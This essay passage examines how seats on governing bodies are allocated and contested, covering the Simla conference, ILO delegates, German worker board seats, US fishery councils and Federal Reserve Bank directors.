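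Jinnah gave a different reason, telling the conference that the choice of Muslim members might look like a small point but affected the League's whole character and status. His case for Pakistan depended on the idea that India's Muslims were a nation and that the League spoke for them. A Muslim who sat in a Muslim seat without the League's approval would have been evidence against that. Menon made the same connection when he urged Wavell to go ahead without the League, arguing that accepting its claim would logically mean accepting Pakistan.

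Congress had just as much at stake. Azad said that if his party had agreed, it would have reduced itself to a sectarian Hindu organisation and thrown away half a century's work. Azad, himself a Muslim, would also have been leading a party that had no right to nominate Muslims.

Jinnah had some evidence for his claim, since the League had done well in recent by-elections. But it was weak in the provinces. A rival party governed Punjab and Congress governed the North-West Frontier Province, both of which had Muslim majorities. The League's ministry in Bengal had fallen, and its ministries in Sindh and Assam survived only because Congress allowed them to.

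Congress had a similar problem with the Scheduled Castes, whom it wanted to include in its own list. Their delegate, N. Sivaraj, objected that they were a separate element in Indian life. When Gandhi argued that only Congress members should represent minorities in the provincial governments, Wavell answered that a minority needed a representative whom it trusted. That principle supported Sivaraj's objection, but it couldn't settle the argument about Muslims, because Muslims disagreed about whom to trust.

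Khizr Hyat Khan, the premier of Punjab, was the most awkward of the Muslims who rejected the League. His Unionist Party governed with support from Muslims, Hindus and Sikhs. Chawla reports that Khizr feared a deal between Congress and the League would bring down his ministry, and that he threatened that it would resign if the council had no Muslim from his party. Wavell could hardly ignore him, because Punjab was the army's main recruiting ground and the war with Japan continued.

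Chawla goes further and concludes that Khizr single-handedly caused Wavell's plan to fail. He has some evidence, since the League had sent word that Jinnah would nominate a Punjabi Muslim acceptable to Khizr if Khizr accepted the League's right to nominate all the Muslims, and Khizr refused. But Congress also rejected the League's claim and, by Chawla's own account, thought it was entitled to two of the five Muslim seats. If Khizr had given way, Wavell would still have faced that objection and Jinnah's demand for a two-thirds rule.

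The default also favoured Jinnah. According to Chawla, Wavell asked London whether he could form a council without the League, and the government refused. The governor of Punjab, who had supported Khizr, also advised against it because he expected any Muslims who took the League's places to face constant abuse in its newspapers and have to depend on Congress. The existing council therefore stayed in office. As The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1945) reported, Azad was indignant that Wavell had not gone ahead, although it had been clear from the start that nothing new would happen without substantial agreement.

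Under that rule the League could stop the new council without holding a seat on it. The League also gained from the delay, winning every Muslim seat in the central legislature in elections that December, though only a small part of the population could vote.

### The interim government of 1946

In 1946 Britain sent three ministers, known as the Cabinet Mission, to negotiate India's independence. On 16 June they and Wavell tried to avoid the question of who could nominate members of an interim government by choosing the members themselves. Their statement, which *Behind the scenes* reproduces from the official transfer-of-power documents, named fourteen people: five from the League, six Hindus from Congress (one of them from the Scheduled Castes), a Sikh, an Indian Christian and a Parsi.

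The League complained that nobody had asked its leader, Jinnah, for a list. At Simla the parties had fought over the seats reserved for Muslims. This time Congress wanted to give one of its own six places to a Muslim, and Jinnah objected even though the League would not have lost a seat.

*Congress and the Cabinet Mission's arguments over inclusion of a Congress Muslim* contains the minutes of a 23 June meeting on this dispute. Azad said Jinnah had accepted at Simla that Congress could appoint anyone it liked as long as it left the League's quota alone. The British ministers said they had never agreed that only the League could nominate Muslims, but they asked Congress not to press the point on this occasion because they thought Jinnah would otherwise stay out and there would be no coalition. Vallabhbhai Patel, another Congress leader, replied that this gave Jinnah a veto.

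Azad also complained that Wavell was refusing a name that Congress wanted for one of its own seats. When Azad had earlier objected to a League nominee who had just lost an election, Wavell had written back that no party could object to another's names. Congress rejected the proposal on 25 June.

In a letter to Wavell on 12 June, Gandhi had suggested another method. The parties should meet and draw up a joint list, and if they failed, the Viceroy should judge their separate lists on merit and accept one of them whole. This resembles final-offer arbitration. Each party has a reason to submit a moderate list, because an extreme one will probably lose to its rival's. The lottery in the Jay Treaty gave neither side that reason. Gandhi's method would still have needed a judge whom both parties trusted, and Jinnah had already accused Wavell of setting a snare for the League. The losing party might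 also have refused to serve.

Wavell installed an interim government in September 1946, led by Jawaharlal Nehru of Congress, and the League joined it in October. Each party then used its own seats to contradict the other's claims. Congress kept a Muslim, Asaf Ali, among its ministers, and the League gave one of its five places to Jogendra Nath Mandal, a Hindu from the Scheduled Castes. Gandhi had warned Wavell of something like this before Simla, saying he was quite capable of advising Congress to nominate no Hindus at all.

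Jinnah also obtained part of the protection he had asked for at Simla. In a letter to Jinnah on 4 October, Wavell said that he and his ministers agreed it would be fatal to decide major communal issues by a vote in the cabinet. The two parties still never worked as one government, and Britain partitioned India in August 1947. A better rule on nominations would probably not have prevented that, because the parties disagreed about whether India should remain a single country.

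### Choosing a delegate for a country's workers

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919 and now a UN agency, sets international labour standards. Every member state sends four delegates to its annual conference, two representing the government, one representing employers and one representing workers. Delegates vote individually, so a workers' delegate can vote against her government.

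The conference needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a convention, a treaty that member states may then ratify. Employers have a quarter of the votes, so they can't block a convention alone. If every delegate votes and the employers vote together, they need just over one in six government delegates to join them to block it.

Governments formally nominate all four delegates and pay their travel costs, so they could easily send a compliant trade unionist. The ILO's constitution therefore requires them to choose the employers' and workers' delegates in agreement with each group's most representative organisations, where these exist. The conference can refuse, by a two-thirds vote, to admit a delegate chosen in any other way. If a government names an employers' delegate but leaves the workers' seat empty, the employers' delegate may speak but not vote.

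The constitution doesn't define "most representative", and the Netherlands soon had a dispute about it. For the 1921 conference, the Dutch government agreed on a delegate with three smaller union federations, which together had about 280,000 members. The largest federation, with about 220,000 members, protested that the government could not pass it over.

The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, answered the question in its first advisory opinion, in July 1922. It sided with the Dutch government, reasoning that the delegate represented all workers in the Netherlands and not any one federation. The court said a government should try to reach agreement with all the most representative organisations but didn't need the consent of every one, because otherwise a single organisation could block an agreement that most workers wanted.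 The number of members was an important test of how representative an organisation was, but not the only one.

To apply this reasoning at Simla, Wavell would have had to ask whether the Muslims outside the League together had more support than the League. The Dutch government could at least compare the federations' membership figures, but nobody could answer this question with confidence because India had not held a general election since the 1930s.

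Membership figures are less useful when a government controls the organisations. After the Soviet Union rejoined the ILO in 1954, employers from other countries objected that its employers' delegates managed factories for the state and so in effect gave the Soviet government a third delegate. The conference seated them anyway. Its rules assumed that employers were independent of their governments, but a country where the state owned industry had no independent employers to consult.

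### The employers' refusal of 2012

Employers' and workers' delegates also sit as two groups with their own spokespeople, and some of the ILO's work depends on the groups agreeing. Every year a committee of the conference questions roughly twenty-five governments that may have broken conventions they ratified. The groups negotiate the list of cases, drawing on the reports of a separate committee of independent legal experts.

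In June 2012 the employers refused to agree to a list because, they objected, the experts had for decades read a right to strike into Convention 87, a 1948 treaty on freedom of association. The text gives some support to both sides. It never mentions strikes but guarantees organisations the right to organise their activities, as Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* explains. Of the ILO's 187 member states, 157 have ratified the convention.

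The committee examined no individual cases that year, for the first time since it began work in the 1920s. The employers held a quarter of the conference's votes, too few to repeal Convention 87, but they could block the list of cases because it needed both groups' consent and there was no fallback if either refused. The governments due for questioning gained most from the refusal, including some whose cases had nothing to do with strikes.

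The committee took up cases again in 2013, and in 2015 the two groups issued a joint statement that let its work continue without settling what the convention meant. According to Fietta's *ICJ renders its Advisory Opinion on the Right to Strike*, attempts to resolve the dispute inside the ILO failed, and in November 2023 its Governing Body referred the question to the International Court of Justice. Governments have half the seats on the Governing Body, while employers and workers have a quarter each. The employers opposed the referral but couldn't stop it, because it needed only a majority.

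The court gave its opinion, *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), on 21 May 2026. It confirmed that the Governing Body had the power to request it, and found by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right to strike of workers and their organisations. UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026) reports that the judges stressed they were not defining the exact scope of the right. Employers and unions can therefore still argue about, for instance, which workers a government may forbid to strike.

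Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) calls the opinion a turning point but probably not the end of the matter. The court ruled on what the treaty means and had no reason to address how the committee chooses its cases. Either group could hold up the list again over another grievance.

### Worker seats in German companies

A large German company has a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints the managers, can dismiss them, and approves major decisions. Since the 1950s, German law has reserved some of the supervisory board's seats for workers, a system called codetermination. The workers' share of seats depends on which of three laws covers the company.

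| Law | Companies covered | Workers' share of seats | If workers and shareholders split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Coal and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees | Half, not counting one neutral member | The neutral member decides |
| 1952 | Most other stock corporations, and limited companies with more than 500 employees | One third | The shareholders win |
| 1976 | Companies with more than 2,000 employees | Half | The chair votes a second time |

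The 1951 law came closest to equality between workers and shareholders. Unions had won equal seats in the steel industry under British occupation and threatened to strike when they feared losing them. A typical board has five members from each side and an eleventh, who needs at least three votes from each side. The eleventh member has the same job as the neutral chair of an arbitration tribunal.

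In 1976 parliament gave shareholders and workers equal numbers of seats on the boards of large companies in other industries, but left out the neutral member. The board elects its chair by a two-thirds majority. If nobody gets that many votes, the shareholders' members choose the chair alone and the workers' members choose the deputy. When a vote ends in a tie, the board votes again, and after a second tie the chair may cast an extra vote. The shareholders' side therefore can't lose as long as its members vote together, but on a board of twenty, the ten workers' members have a majority if just one shareholders' member votes with them.

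There is also a dispute over who should represent the workers. The workforce elects all ten members on the workers' side, directly or through delegates, but three must be union nominees, who may come from outside the company, and one must be a senior executive. Unions disliked the executive's seat from the start, because a senior executive owes her career to the managers whom the board supervises. If she votes with the shareholders, the workers lose eleven to nine and the chair doesn't need the extra vote.

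The people who elected a worker member can remove her by a three-quarters vote. The company pays all board members' fees. To keep the fees from giving the company influence over their members on the board, the unions require those members to give most of the money to a foundation linked to the union movement.

Companies and employers' associations challenged the 1976 law as a violation of shareholders' property rights. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld it in March 1979. The judges relied heavily on the chair's extra vote, which unions saw as the law's main weakness. That vote gave the shareholders' side the final say, so workers had slightly less than equal power. The judges didn't decide whether full equality would also have been constitutional.

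### The effects of worker seats

Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid (2004), in *Capital, Labor, and the Firm*, compared large listed German companies in which workers had half the board seats with those in which they had a third. The stock market valued the first group 31% lower. Gorton and Schmid also found signs that these companies kept larger payrolls than their owners would have chosen. Shareholders seemed to resist by having the companies take on more debt, which leaves managers less cash to spend, and by linking board members' pay to company results.

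These findings suggest that worker members with half the seats serve workers at the shareholders' expense. But the law gives workers half the seats in companies with more than 2,000 employees, so the comparison is also between bigger and smaller companies. Statistical adjustments for size may not remove all the other differences between them. Share prices measure only what owners expect to receive. If a company keeps workers it would otherwise dismiss, some of the shareholders' loss is the workers' gain, so a lower share price doesn't show that the two groups together are worse off.

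*Labor in the Boardroom*, by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021), uses a better comparison. In August 1994 Germany abolished the one-third quota for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, while older ones had to keep it. The researchers could therefore compare companies founded shortly before the change, which had worker members, with similar ones founded shortly after, which did not. Companies of different ages might differ for other reasons, so they also checked whether limited companies, which the change didn't affect, showed the same difference between older and newer firms.

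They found no effect on wages, on the spread of wages within companies or on the workers' share of what a company produced. If anything, companies with worker members on the board invested more, although economists had worried that owners would invest less if those members could later demand a share of the returns.

This is stronger causal evidence than Gorton and Schmid had, but it concerns a weaker quota in smaller companies. With only a third of the seats, worker members couldn't outvote a united shareholders' side, so they had to rely on persuasion and on what they learned at meetings. The result is weak evidence about boards on which one defector can give workers a majority, so both studies could be right.

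### How Volkswagen's managers bought a worker representative

Workers have unusual influence at Volkswagen. They have ten of the supervisory board's twenty seats, and the state of Lower Saxony, a large shareholder with an interest in local jobs, appoints two of the other ten. When the state's appointees side with the workers, together they have a majority of twelve votes. The board appoints the company's managers, who therefore have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the workers' leaders.

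In 2005 it emerged that Volkswagen had been paying for good relations with employee representatives. Klaus Volkert sat on the supervisory board and led the works council, the elected body that negotiates with managers on behalf of employees. Peter Hartz, the personnel director, had approved special bonuses for Volkert worth almost €2 million over about ten years. The company had also paid for works council members' luxury trips and for prostitutes. German law forbids employers to favour works council members and entitles them only to the pay they would have earned in their ordinary careers.

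Hartz resigned and in January 2007 received a two-year suspended sentence and a fine. A year later a court sentenced Volkert to two years and nine months in prison. The courts established that the managers had paid him to secure his goodwill. It is harder to tell whether he gave up anything in return, because a labour leader may support managers' plans to save jobs without any bribe. The case therefore meets Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent more clearly than their requirement that decisions shifted against the people the seat protected.

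Volkswagen's workers had elected Volkert, and the managers had no say in it. The workers could have voted him out, but they didn't know about the money. Preventing this kind of influence requires rules on pay and someone independent to check the accounts, because limits on who may fill a seat can't prevent it.

In a later case over pay at Volkswagen, Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2023 overturned the acquittals of four former personnel managers whom prosecutors had accused of overpaying works council members. Companies complained that they no longer knew how much they could lawfully pay them, and in 2024 parliament amended the law to make the limits clearer.

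## Fishing interests on the US fishery councils

People from the fishing industry have long held most of the appointed seats on the councils that decide how many fish Americans may catch. American fisheries law doesn't reserve any seats for the industry, whereas German law names the groups that get seats on a supervisory board.

The Magnuson Act of 1976, now called the Magnuson-Stevens Act, claimed control of fishing up to 200 nautical miles from the coast and created eight regional councils to manage it. Congress mainly wanted to keep foreign fleets out. *Taking Stock of the Regional Fishery Management Councils* (Eagle, Newkirk and Thompson, 2003) found only a handful of references to the councils in the law's 1,200-page legislative history, and no discussion of alternatives. The councils were a compromise between members of Congress who wanted federal control and those who wanted to leave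 fisheries to the states.

A council writes a plan for each fishery that needs one. The plan limits the catch and divides it among commercial boats, recreational anglers and different ports or types of gear. The National Marine Fisheries Service, part of the Department of Commerce, has one vote on each council and reviews the plans. After 60 days for public comment, the Service has 30 days to approve or reject a plan, and if it does nothing, the plan takes effect. If it rejects the plan, the old rules stay in force while the council writes another, so people who dislike a new restriction can gain from delay. Since 1996 the Service has had to write the rebuilding plan for an overfished stock if the council misses its deadline. The deadline was originally one year after the council learned that the stock was overfished, and the law signed in January 2007 extended it to two.

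### Who fills the seats

Each council includes a fisheries official from every state in its region, but the Secretary of Commerce appoints most of the members. Under *16 U.S.C. § 1852*, the New England council has 18 voting members, and the Secretary appoints 12 of them. The Secretary must choose from names that the governors submit. For each seat reserved for a particular state, the governor proposes at least three people, according to the Code of Federal Regulations, and the appointee serves a three-year term.

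The government pays appointed members for the days they spend on council business. The Secretary can dismiss a member only for cause, if two-thirds of the council's voting members recommend it or the member knowingly broke the rules on financial interests. A member who wants another term needs the governor to nominate her again.

Governors have the right to nominate council members, and the fishing industry does not. But the law requires nominees to know about conserving fish or catching them, and it requires governors to consult commercial and recreational fishing interests before submitting their lists. The Secretary must then try to balance the seats fairly between those two groups. The law has no similar requirement for conservationists or the general public.

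Congress had once been warier of such boards. When Alaska was about to become a state, its governor appointed a fish and game commission of three commercial fishermen, a sports fisherman, a fish processor, a hunter and a trapper. Congress refused to hand over control of the fisheries until Alaska had made adequate provision for managing them in the national interest. The state replaced the commission with a board whose members it had to choose without regard to special interests.

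Okey (2003), in *Membership of the eight Regional Fishery Management Councils in the United States*, counted who held the appointed seats between 1990 and 2001. Commercial fishing interests had 49%, recreational fishing interests 33% and everyone else 17%, and these shares hardly changed over the period. Eagle and colleagues found much the same for 2002, when 83% of appointed members represented fishing. State and federal officials also vote on the councils, so fishing representatives had 51% of all votes, ranging from 43% on the Pacific and Caribbean councils to 61% in New England. Only one council had a member from a national conservation organisation.

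These members generally saw themselves as delegates. In a survey of four councils by Eagle and colleagues, more than 90% of the appointed members who replied said they represented a particular sector of the industry. About half of the voting members replied, but only 24% of those on the Gulf of Mexico council did. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a foundation active in ocean conservation, initiated and paid for the study.

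Okey called the system "industry-captured", but seat counts alone don't show that the councils' decisions served the industry at the public's expense. Some of Eagle and colleagues' other figures suggest that they may have. Fishing representatives had at least half the votes on the New England, Mid-Atlantic, South Atlantic and Gulf councils, where between 37% and 44% of the major stocks of known status were overfished. They had slightly less than half on the Pacific, North Pacific and Western Pacific councils, where the figures were 20%, 0% and 0%. The Caribbean council doesn't fit the pattern, but it had only two major stocks of known status. Eight councils are too few to prove much, and the regions differ in their fish, fleets and history.

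### A quota above the scientists' limit

The best-known failure under the councils is the collapse of New England's groundfish, the bottom-dwelling species that include cod. E Magazine's *Regional Councils* dates the collapse to 1992. Eagle and colleagues reconstructed a less famous case, showing how the council came to allow a larger catch of Gulf of Mexico king mackerel than its scientists advised.

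The mackerel stock was already overfished, and federal scientists thought the quota for the 1992–93 season should be about 5 million pounds and no more than 6.1 million. The council's mackerel committee recommended 6.1 million. Under long-standing policy, recreational anglers would have received 68% of that, or 4.2 million pounds.

The limit had been three fish per angler per trip. The council expected anglers to make about 280,000 trips and assumed that a fish weighed ten pounds, so 4.2 million pounds would allow one and a half fish per trip. Because the limit had to be a whole number, the council would have had to cut it to one. Many members wanted a limit of two, which required a recreational quota of well over 5 million pounds.

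The council raised the total quota to 7.8 million pounds so that both groups could have more, rather than taking the extra fish from commercial fishermen. The new total was almost a million pounds more than even its industry advisers had suggested. The Fisheries Service's delegate voted against the quota because he thought it illegal, but the Service's regional administrator later approved it.

Commercial boats off Florida used up their share early and had to stop in January. Fishermen on the Atlantic coast complained that Gulf coast boats had caught most of it, so the council recommended another 259,000 pounds for the Atlantic fishermen. The season's total catch was 9.8 million pounds. Scientists estimated a more than 80% chance that this exceeded the safe level.

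The council set quotas above the scientists' range in five of the years from 1985 to 1999. More often, it set them near the top of the range. Councils had wide latitude to do this because the estimates were so uncertain. A New England member said scientists might give an estimate of 782 with a 90% chance that the true number was between 325 and 1,275.

Eagle and colleagues concluded that the same body should not decide both how many fish people may catch and who gets to catch them. Dividing a small quota makes enemies, and the easiest way to avoid that is to make the quota bigger. A council would face this temptation even if none of its members owned a boat, although members who answer to one sector probably feel it more.

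Federal review rarely stopped the councils. Between 1980 and 2000, the Fisheries Service rejected part of about 7% of the plans and other proposals it received. Eagle and colleagues estimate that it rejected only one measure in 250. The low rate could also mean that councils avoided proposing things the Service would refuse, but in the mackerel decision, a council went ahead after a warning and got its way.

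### Disclosure and recusal

Council members must disclose their financial interests in fishing, and more than 60% of appointed members reported a direct interest in a fishery that their own council managed. Most of them could still vote on decisions about that fishery. The law exempts them from the criminal conflict-of-interest statute that covers other federal decision-makers, and they have to abstain only if a decision would bring them a benefit substantially out of proportion to what others in the same sector or with the same type of gear would get. The National Marine Fisheries Service set the threshold at a 10% interest in the fishery.

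The owner of 5% of a fleet can therefore vote to raise the whole fleet's quota. The rule keeps members from voting themselves an advantage over their direct competitors, but critics of the councils worry more about votes that help the whole fleet and harm the fish stocks. Eagle and colleagues asked the Service for records of every formal recusal since 1997 and received records of two, though the councils had made thousands of decisions in that time. About a third of the members they surveyed had at some point thought that a colleague's financial interest made it unfair for that colleague to vote.

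In 2007, Congress extended the disclosure requirement to cover lobbying and advocacy. It kept the same test for recusal but changed what the councils could decide.

### The scientific ceiling

Eagle and colleagues wanted a national agency to set catch limits and the councils only to divide the catch. Congress made a smaller change. The law that President George W. Bush signed in January 2007 let the councils keep both jobs but capped the catch limits they could set.

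The process begins with a stock assessment, which estimates how many fish there are and how large a catch would amount to overfishing. Each council's scientific and statistical committee usually lowers that catch figure to allow for uncertainty, and the council cannot set the annual limit above the committee's number. The council then divides the limit among the sectors, as it always has. The plan must include measures to correct for any catch over the limit, such as closing the season early or reducing the next year's limit.

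A ceiling of 6.1 million pounds would have changed the mackerel decision. The council gave anglers 5.3 million pounds in 1992. Under the ceiling, that would have left commercial fishermen with 0.8 million pounds instead of the 1.9 million they could normally expect, and their representatives would have had strong reason to object. When the total can't grow, one sector can gain fish only if another loses them, so rival fishing interests restrain each other. Without the ceiling, the council could satisfy both sectors, so they had little reason to do so.

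The North Pacific council, which manages the waters off Alaska, had worked in a similar way for years. It rarely if ever set a limit above its scientists' advice, and it capped the total groundfish catch in the Bering Sea at 2 million tonnes even when the scientists would have allowed more. Industry representatives held 71% of its appointed seats. Eagle and colleagues suggest that the habit goes back to the council's early years, when foreign fleets caught most of the fish and strict limits did Americans little harm. If they are right, the council accepted scientific limits before there was a powerful local industry to oppose them, and other councils could not simply repeat that history.

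Each council can influence the ceiling because it appoints the members of its own scientific committee. Members must by law be government employees, academics or independent experts with strong scientific credentials, and they too must disclose their financial interests. The council also adopts the rule that determines how far the committee lowers the ceiling to account for uncertainty, although federal guidelines don't allow a rule that makes overfishing more likely than not. A council that wants a higher limit can still try to get one by choosing more accommodating scientists or accepting more risk, but both are slower and easier to notice than voting for a larger number.

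### Overfishing before and after

To fisheries managers, overfishing means catching fish from a stock too fast, and an overfished stock is one whose population is already too small. A stock can be subject to overfishing without being overfished, and vice versa. The 2002 figures come from Eagle and colleagues, and the 2024 figures come from *Status of Stocks 2024*, the latest annual report from the Fisheries Service, now called NOAA Fisheries.

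| | 2002 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject to overfishing | 66 of 274 stocks with known status (24%) | 23 of 372 (6%) |
| Overfished | 86 of 237 stocks with known status (36%) | 42 of 263 (16%) |

The Service also counts 51 stocks that have fully recovered since 2000. In 2003, by contrast, Eagle and colleagues noted that the Service had taken a few dozen stocks off the overfished list but did not claim that any had reached the target population.

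Some of the improvement probably has other causes. A 1996 law already required the councils to rebuild overfished stocks, normally within ten years, and the Pacific council made the unpopular decision to close rockfish fisheries in 2002. The list of stocks also shrank from 932 entries in 2002 to 522 in 2024, and a stock that leaves the list can't count as overfished. Scientists have assessed more of the remaining stocks, and if most of the newly assessed ones are healthy, the percentages fall without any change in fishing. But the number of stocks subject to overfishing fell too, by nearly two-thirds, and assessing more healthy stocks can't lower that number.

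Ocean conditions and revised science can also move a stock from one category to another. The only stock the Service declared rebuilt in 2024, Pacific bluefin tuna, recovered after international commissions reduced the catch of young fish.

The ceiling applied to every council, so there are no American fisheries without one to compare against. It probably reduced overfishing, because it stopped councils from making the same decision that had caused trouble before, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

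Rebuilding has gone less well than the fall in overfishing would suggest. *Drifting Off Course* (2026), by the advocacy group Ocean Conservancy, cites the Service's own analysis, which found that 65% of stocks in rebuilding plans had flat or falling population estimates.

### The case for the councils

In a statement for the system's fiftieth anniversary, carried in Samoa News' *50 Years of Regional Fisheries Management* (2026), the eight councils credited the system with rebuilding stocks and basing decisions on science and "on-the-water experience". In defense of the system, council members told Eagle and colleagues that the people who fish know the most about the fishery and have the most to lose if it fails. One added that competitors are the quickest to point out when a member is voting in his own financial interest.

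That last argument is sound for decisions about shares of the catch, where competitors oppose each other, but weak for decisions about the total catch, because they all gain from a higher total. As for the long term, Eagle and colleagues cite research finding that people who depend on a shared resource usually avoid a sacrifice now and trust that gloomy forecasts will turn out wrong. A fisherman with a loan to repay may also need this year's catch to stay in business.

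Fishermen can also share what they know without having a vote. In Norway and Iceland, where fishing matters far more to the economy than in the United States, fishermen sit on advisory bodies and government agencies make the decisions.

Defenders also expect fishermen to obey limits that other fishermen helped to set. The king mackerel fishery is evidence against this, since the 1992–93 catch exceeded even the generous quota by about 2 million pounds. The Fisheries Service reports that about 91% of stocks stayed within their limits in 2024. By then, however, limits were firmer and the plans were required to correct overruns, so that figure doesn't show whether the fishermen's seats made any difference.

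Many fishermen don't accept the councils' decisions as their own. Saving Seafood (2026) reports that the New England council infuriated local fishermen in 2023 when it cut the haddock limit by more than 80% and added restrictions on cod. The cuts also led fishermen to argue in court that the councils were unconstitutional. With the industry so strong on the council, it would have been easier to allow a larger catch, so cuts on this scale suggest that the ceiling works.

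### *Lofstad v. Raimondo*

In 2022 the Mid-Atlantic council gave commercial boats a smaller share of the summer flounder, scup and black sea bass catch, and recreational fishing a larger one. Two commercial fishermen, Raymond Lofstad and Gus Lovgren, sued. They argued that council members were senior federal officers, whom the US Constitution requires the president to nominate and the Senate to confirm.

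The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, largely agreed in *Lofstad v. Raimondo* (September 2024). It held that proposing a plan is only advice, because the Secretary can reject it for any reason. But the law gave each council a veto over three of the Secretary's actions. She needed approval from a majority of the council to restrict who may enter a fishery, and from three-quarters of it to repeal a plan or hand a fishery over to certain states. Nobody could overrule a refusal, so the court concluded that the members held the power of senior officers without the required appointment.

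The judges removed only the three vetoes. They left everything else in place, including the appointments and the new division of the catch, which had cost Lofstad and Lovgren money. Judge Marjorie Rendell dissented because she doubted that the vetoes amounted to significant authority when only the Secretary could issue regulations.

The ruling changed little in the councils' daily work. Acting Solicitor General Sarah Harris (2025) told Congress that the government would not appeal because the vetoes were "rarely invoked" and the court had upheld the law's main features. A plan still takes effect if the Secretary does nothing, and the Secretary still chooses council members from the governors' lists. Even a complete victory for the fishermen would not have barred their industry from the councils, because the constitutional rule governs who appoints members, and a president could nominate the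 same people. The ruling did remove one protection, since the vetoes had let a council stop a Secretary from repealing a plan that conserved fish.

Other courts have since reached similar results. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) left a Gulf council amendment and its regulation in force. It too objected only to the vetoes and removed them, as 600 Camp's *Nothing Fishy Here* (2026) explains. A month later, in the case over New England's limits, a First Circuit panel described the council as advisory and refused to invalidate the cuts, in an opinion by Judge Sandra Lynch (2026). In September the Eleventh Circuit found that the Gulf council's members held their seats unlawfully but still upheld a cut of more than 80% in the catch of gag grouper, according to Caruso's *Court finds constitutional violation in fishery council, lets rule stand anyway* (2026), published by the legal foundation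 that had represented Lofstad.

### Federal cuts since 2025

The executive branch has changed the system more than the courts have. A 2025 executive order directed agencies to make American seafood more competitive. Writing as head of the Fisheries Service, Piñeiro Soler (2026) said in *Advancing Agency-Level Reforms to Restore American Seafood Competitiveness* that fishermen needed the government to remove bureaucratic barriers.

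The Western Pacific council used the order to press for its highest priority, an end to fishing bans in the region's marine national monuments. In March 2026 it recommended reopening waters around Rose Atoll in American Samoa to commercial fishing, and President Trump reopened them in June (Samoa News, *WestPac to discuss fishing access at September meeting*, 2026). The scientific ceiling limits the catch from a managed stock but doesn't determine whether a protected area stays closed, so on questions like this a council is as free to side with the industry as it was before 2007.

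The Service has also lost many of its scientific staff. Merrick Burton, the Pacific council's executive director, estimated in KNKX's *Fewer fish in West Coast waters will be federally regulated* (2026) that about 40% of the Service's staff in his region had gone. In October, Ocean Conservancy complained in *Recent Trends Impacting U.S. Fisheries and American Seafood* (2025) that the annual stock report, normally published in spring, had still not come out.

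Because it had fewer staff, the Service told the councils to rank their stocks by value and risk and concentrate on fewer of them. The councils jointly objected to the Service's handling of this, but the Pacific council has voted to drop 47 groundfish stocks from active federal management. Washington State's representative persuaded the council to keep monitoring six species found off the state's coast. Once the change is final, several popular species, including blue and deacon rockfish, will have no federal catch limit and therefore no scientific ceiling.

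## Banks, brokers and auditors on the boards of their regulators

American banks have a formal right to put people on the boards of the regional Federal Reserve Banks, which examine many of those banks for soundness. The US fishing industry has no such right over fishery councils. Brokerage firms also elect some members of their regulator's board. Auditors never elected the board that oversaw them, but they funded it for 25 years.

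### Why banks elect six directors out of nine

The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, has a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks. Congress created the system in 1913 as a compromise between bankers, who wanted to run a central bank themselves, and politicians who didn't trust them to. The president appoints the governors with the Senate's consent. In each region, the commercial banks that join the system must buy stock in their Reserve Bank, and in return they elect most of its nine directors. They can't sell the stock, and holding more of it doesn't give a bank extra votes.

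Each Reserve Bank has three directors in each of three classes.

| Class | Who chooses them | Whom they represent | May they work for a bank? | Do they help choose the Reserve Bank's president? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Member banks | Member banks | Yes | Not since 2010 |
| B | Member banks | The public | No | Yes |
| C | Board of Governors | The public | No, and they may not own bank stock | Yes |

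The law sorts member banks by size into three groups, and each group elects one Class A and one Class B director, so neither the largest banks nor the far more numerous small ones can take every seat. Directors serve three-year terms, normally no more than two, and the Board of Governors can remove them. They are paid little compared with corporate directors.

Many of the elections are a formality. The economist Renée Adams found in *Good News for Some Banks* that only 32% of Class A elections and 8% of Class B elections between 1990 and 2009 were contested. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the system in *Federal Reserve Bank Governance* (October 2011). It reported that a Reserve Bank usually finds and vets the candidates for both classes, even though the winners will oversee it. The member banks usually elect these candidates,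 and turnout is often low.

Trade associations may matter more for the bankers' own seats. Adams revives a 1937 argument that local banking associations control who stands for election, which discourages outsiders. In her data, nearly half of the biographies of Class A nominees mention a leadership position in a banking association.

The public's seats have not gone to a wide range of people either. Class B and C directors are supposed to reflect the interests of farming, commerce, industry, services, labour and consumers. Reserve Bank officials told GAO that they had trouble recruiting labour and consumer representatives, partly because directors have to stay out of politics. A congressional study that Adams cites found that 48% of Class B directors in 1990 had once worked for a bank or sat on a bank's board.

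### What the directors control

A Reserve Bank's directors approve its budget and oversee its management. At least every two weeks they propose a discount rate, the interest rate the Reserve Bank charges on short-term loans to banks. The Board of Governors must approve any change. The directors also appoint the Reserve Bank's president, subject to the Board's approval. The president takes part in setting national interest rates and heads the staff who examine banks.

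The directors don't decide how to treat any particular bank. The Board of Governors has legal authority over supervision and delegates examinations to the Reserve Banks' staff, who answer to the Board through their bank's president. A director who wanted gentler treatment for her bank would have to seek it through the choice of president, the budget or a private conversation.

GAO looked for signs that directors had influenced bank supervision. It read the minutes of all twelve Reserve Bank boards from November 2007 to October 2010, and interviewed and surveyed directors. It found that directors took no part in decisions about examination ratings or possible penalties, but some voted on budgets and appointments for the supervision department. Only four of the twelve Reserve Banks had written the limits on their directors' role into their by-laws.

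The question had become urgent during the financial crisis because the Reserve Banks lent more than a trillion dollars to financial firms between late 2007 and mid-2010. GAO identified at least 18 current and former directors with ties to institutions that borrowed. It found no evidence that the boards took part in lending decisions, and the directors' firms borrowed on the same terms as other borrowers. According to American Banker's *GAO Fears Conflicts of Interest at Fed*, Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, replied that GAO had found no evidence of special treatment.

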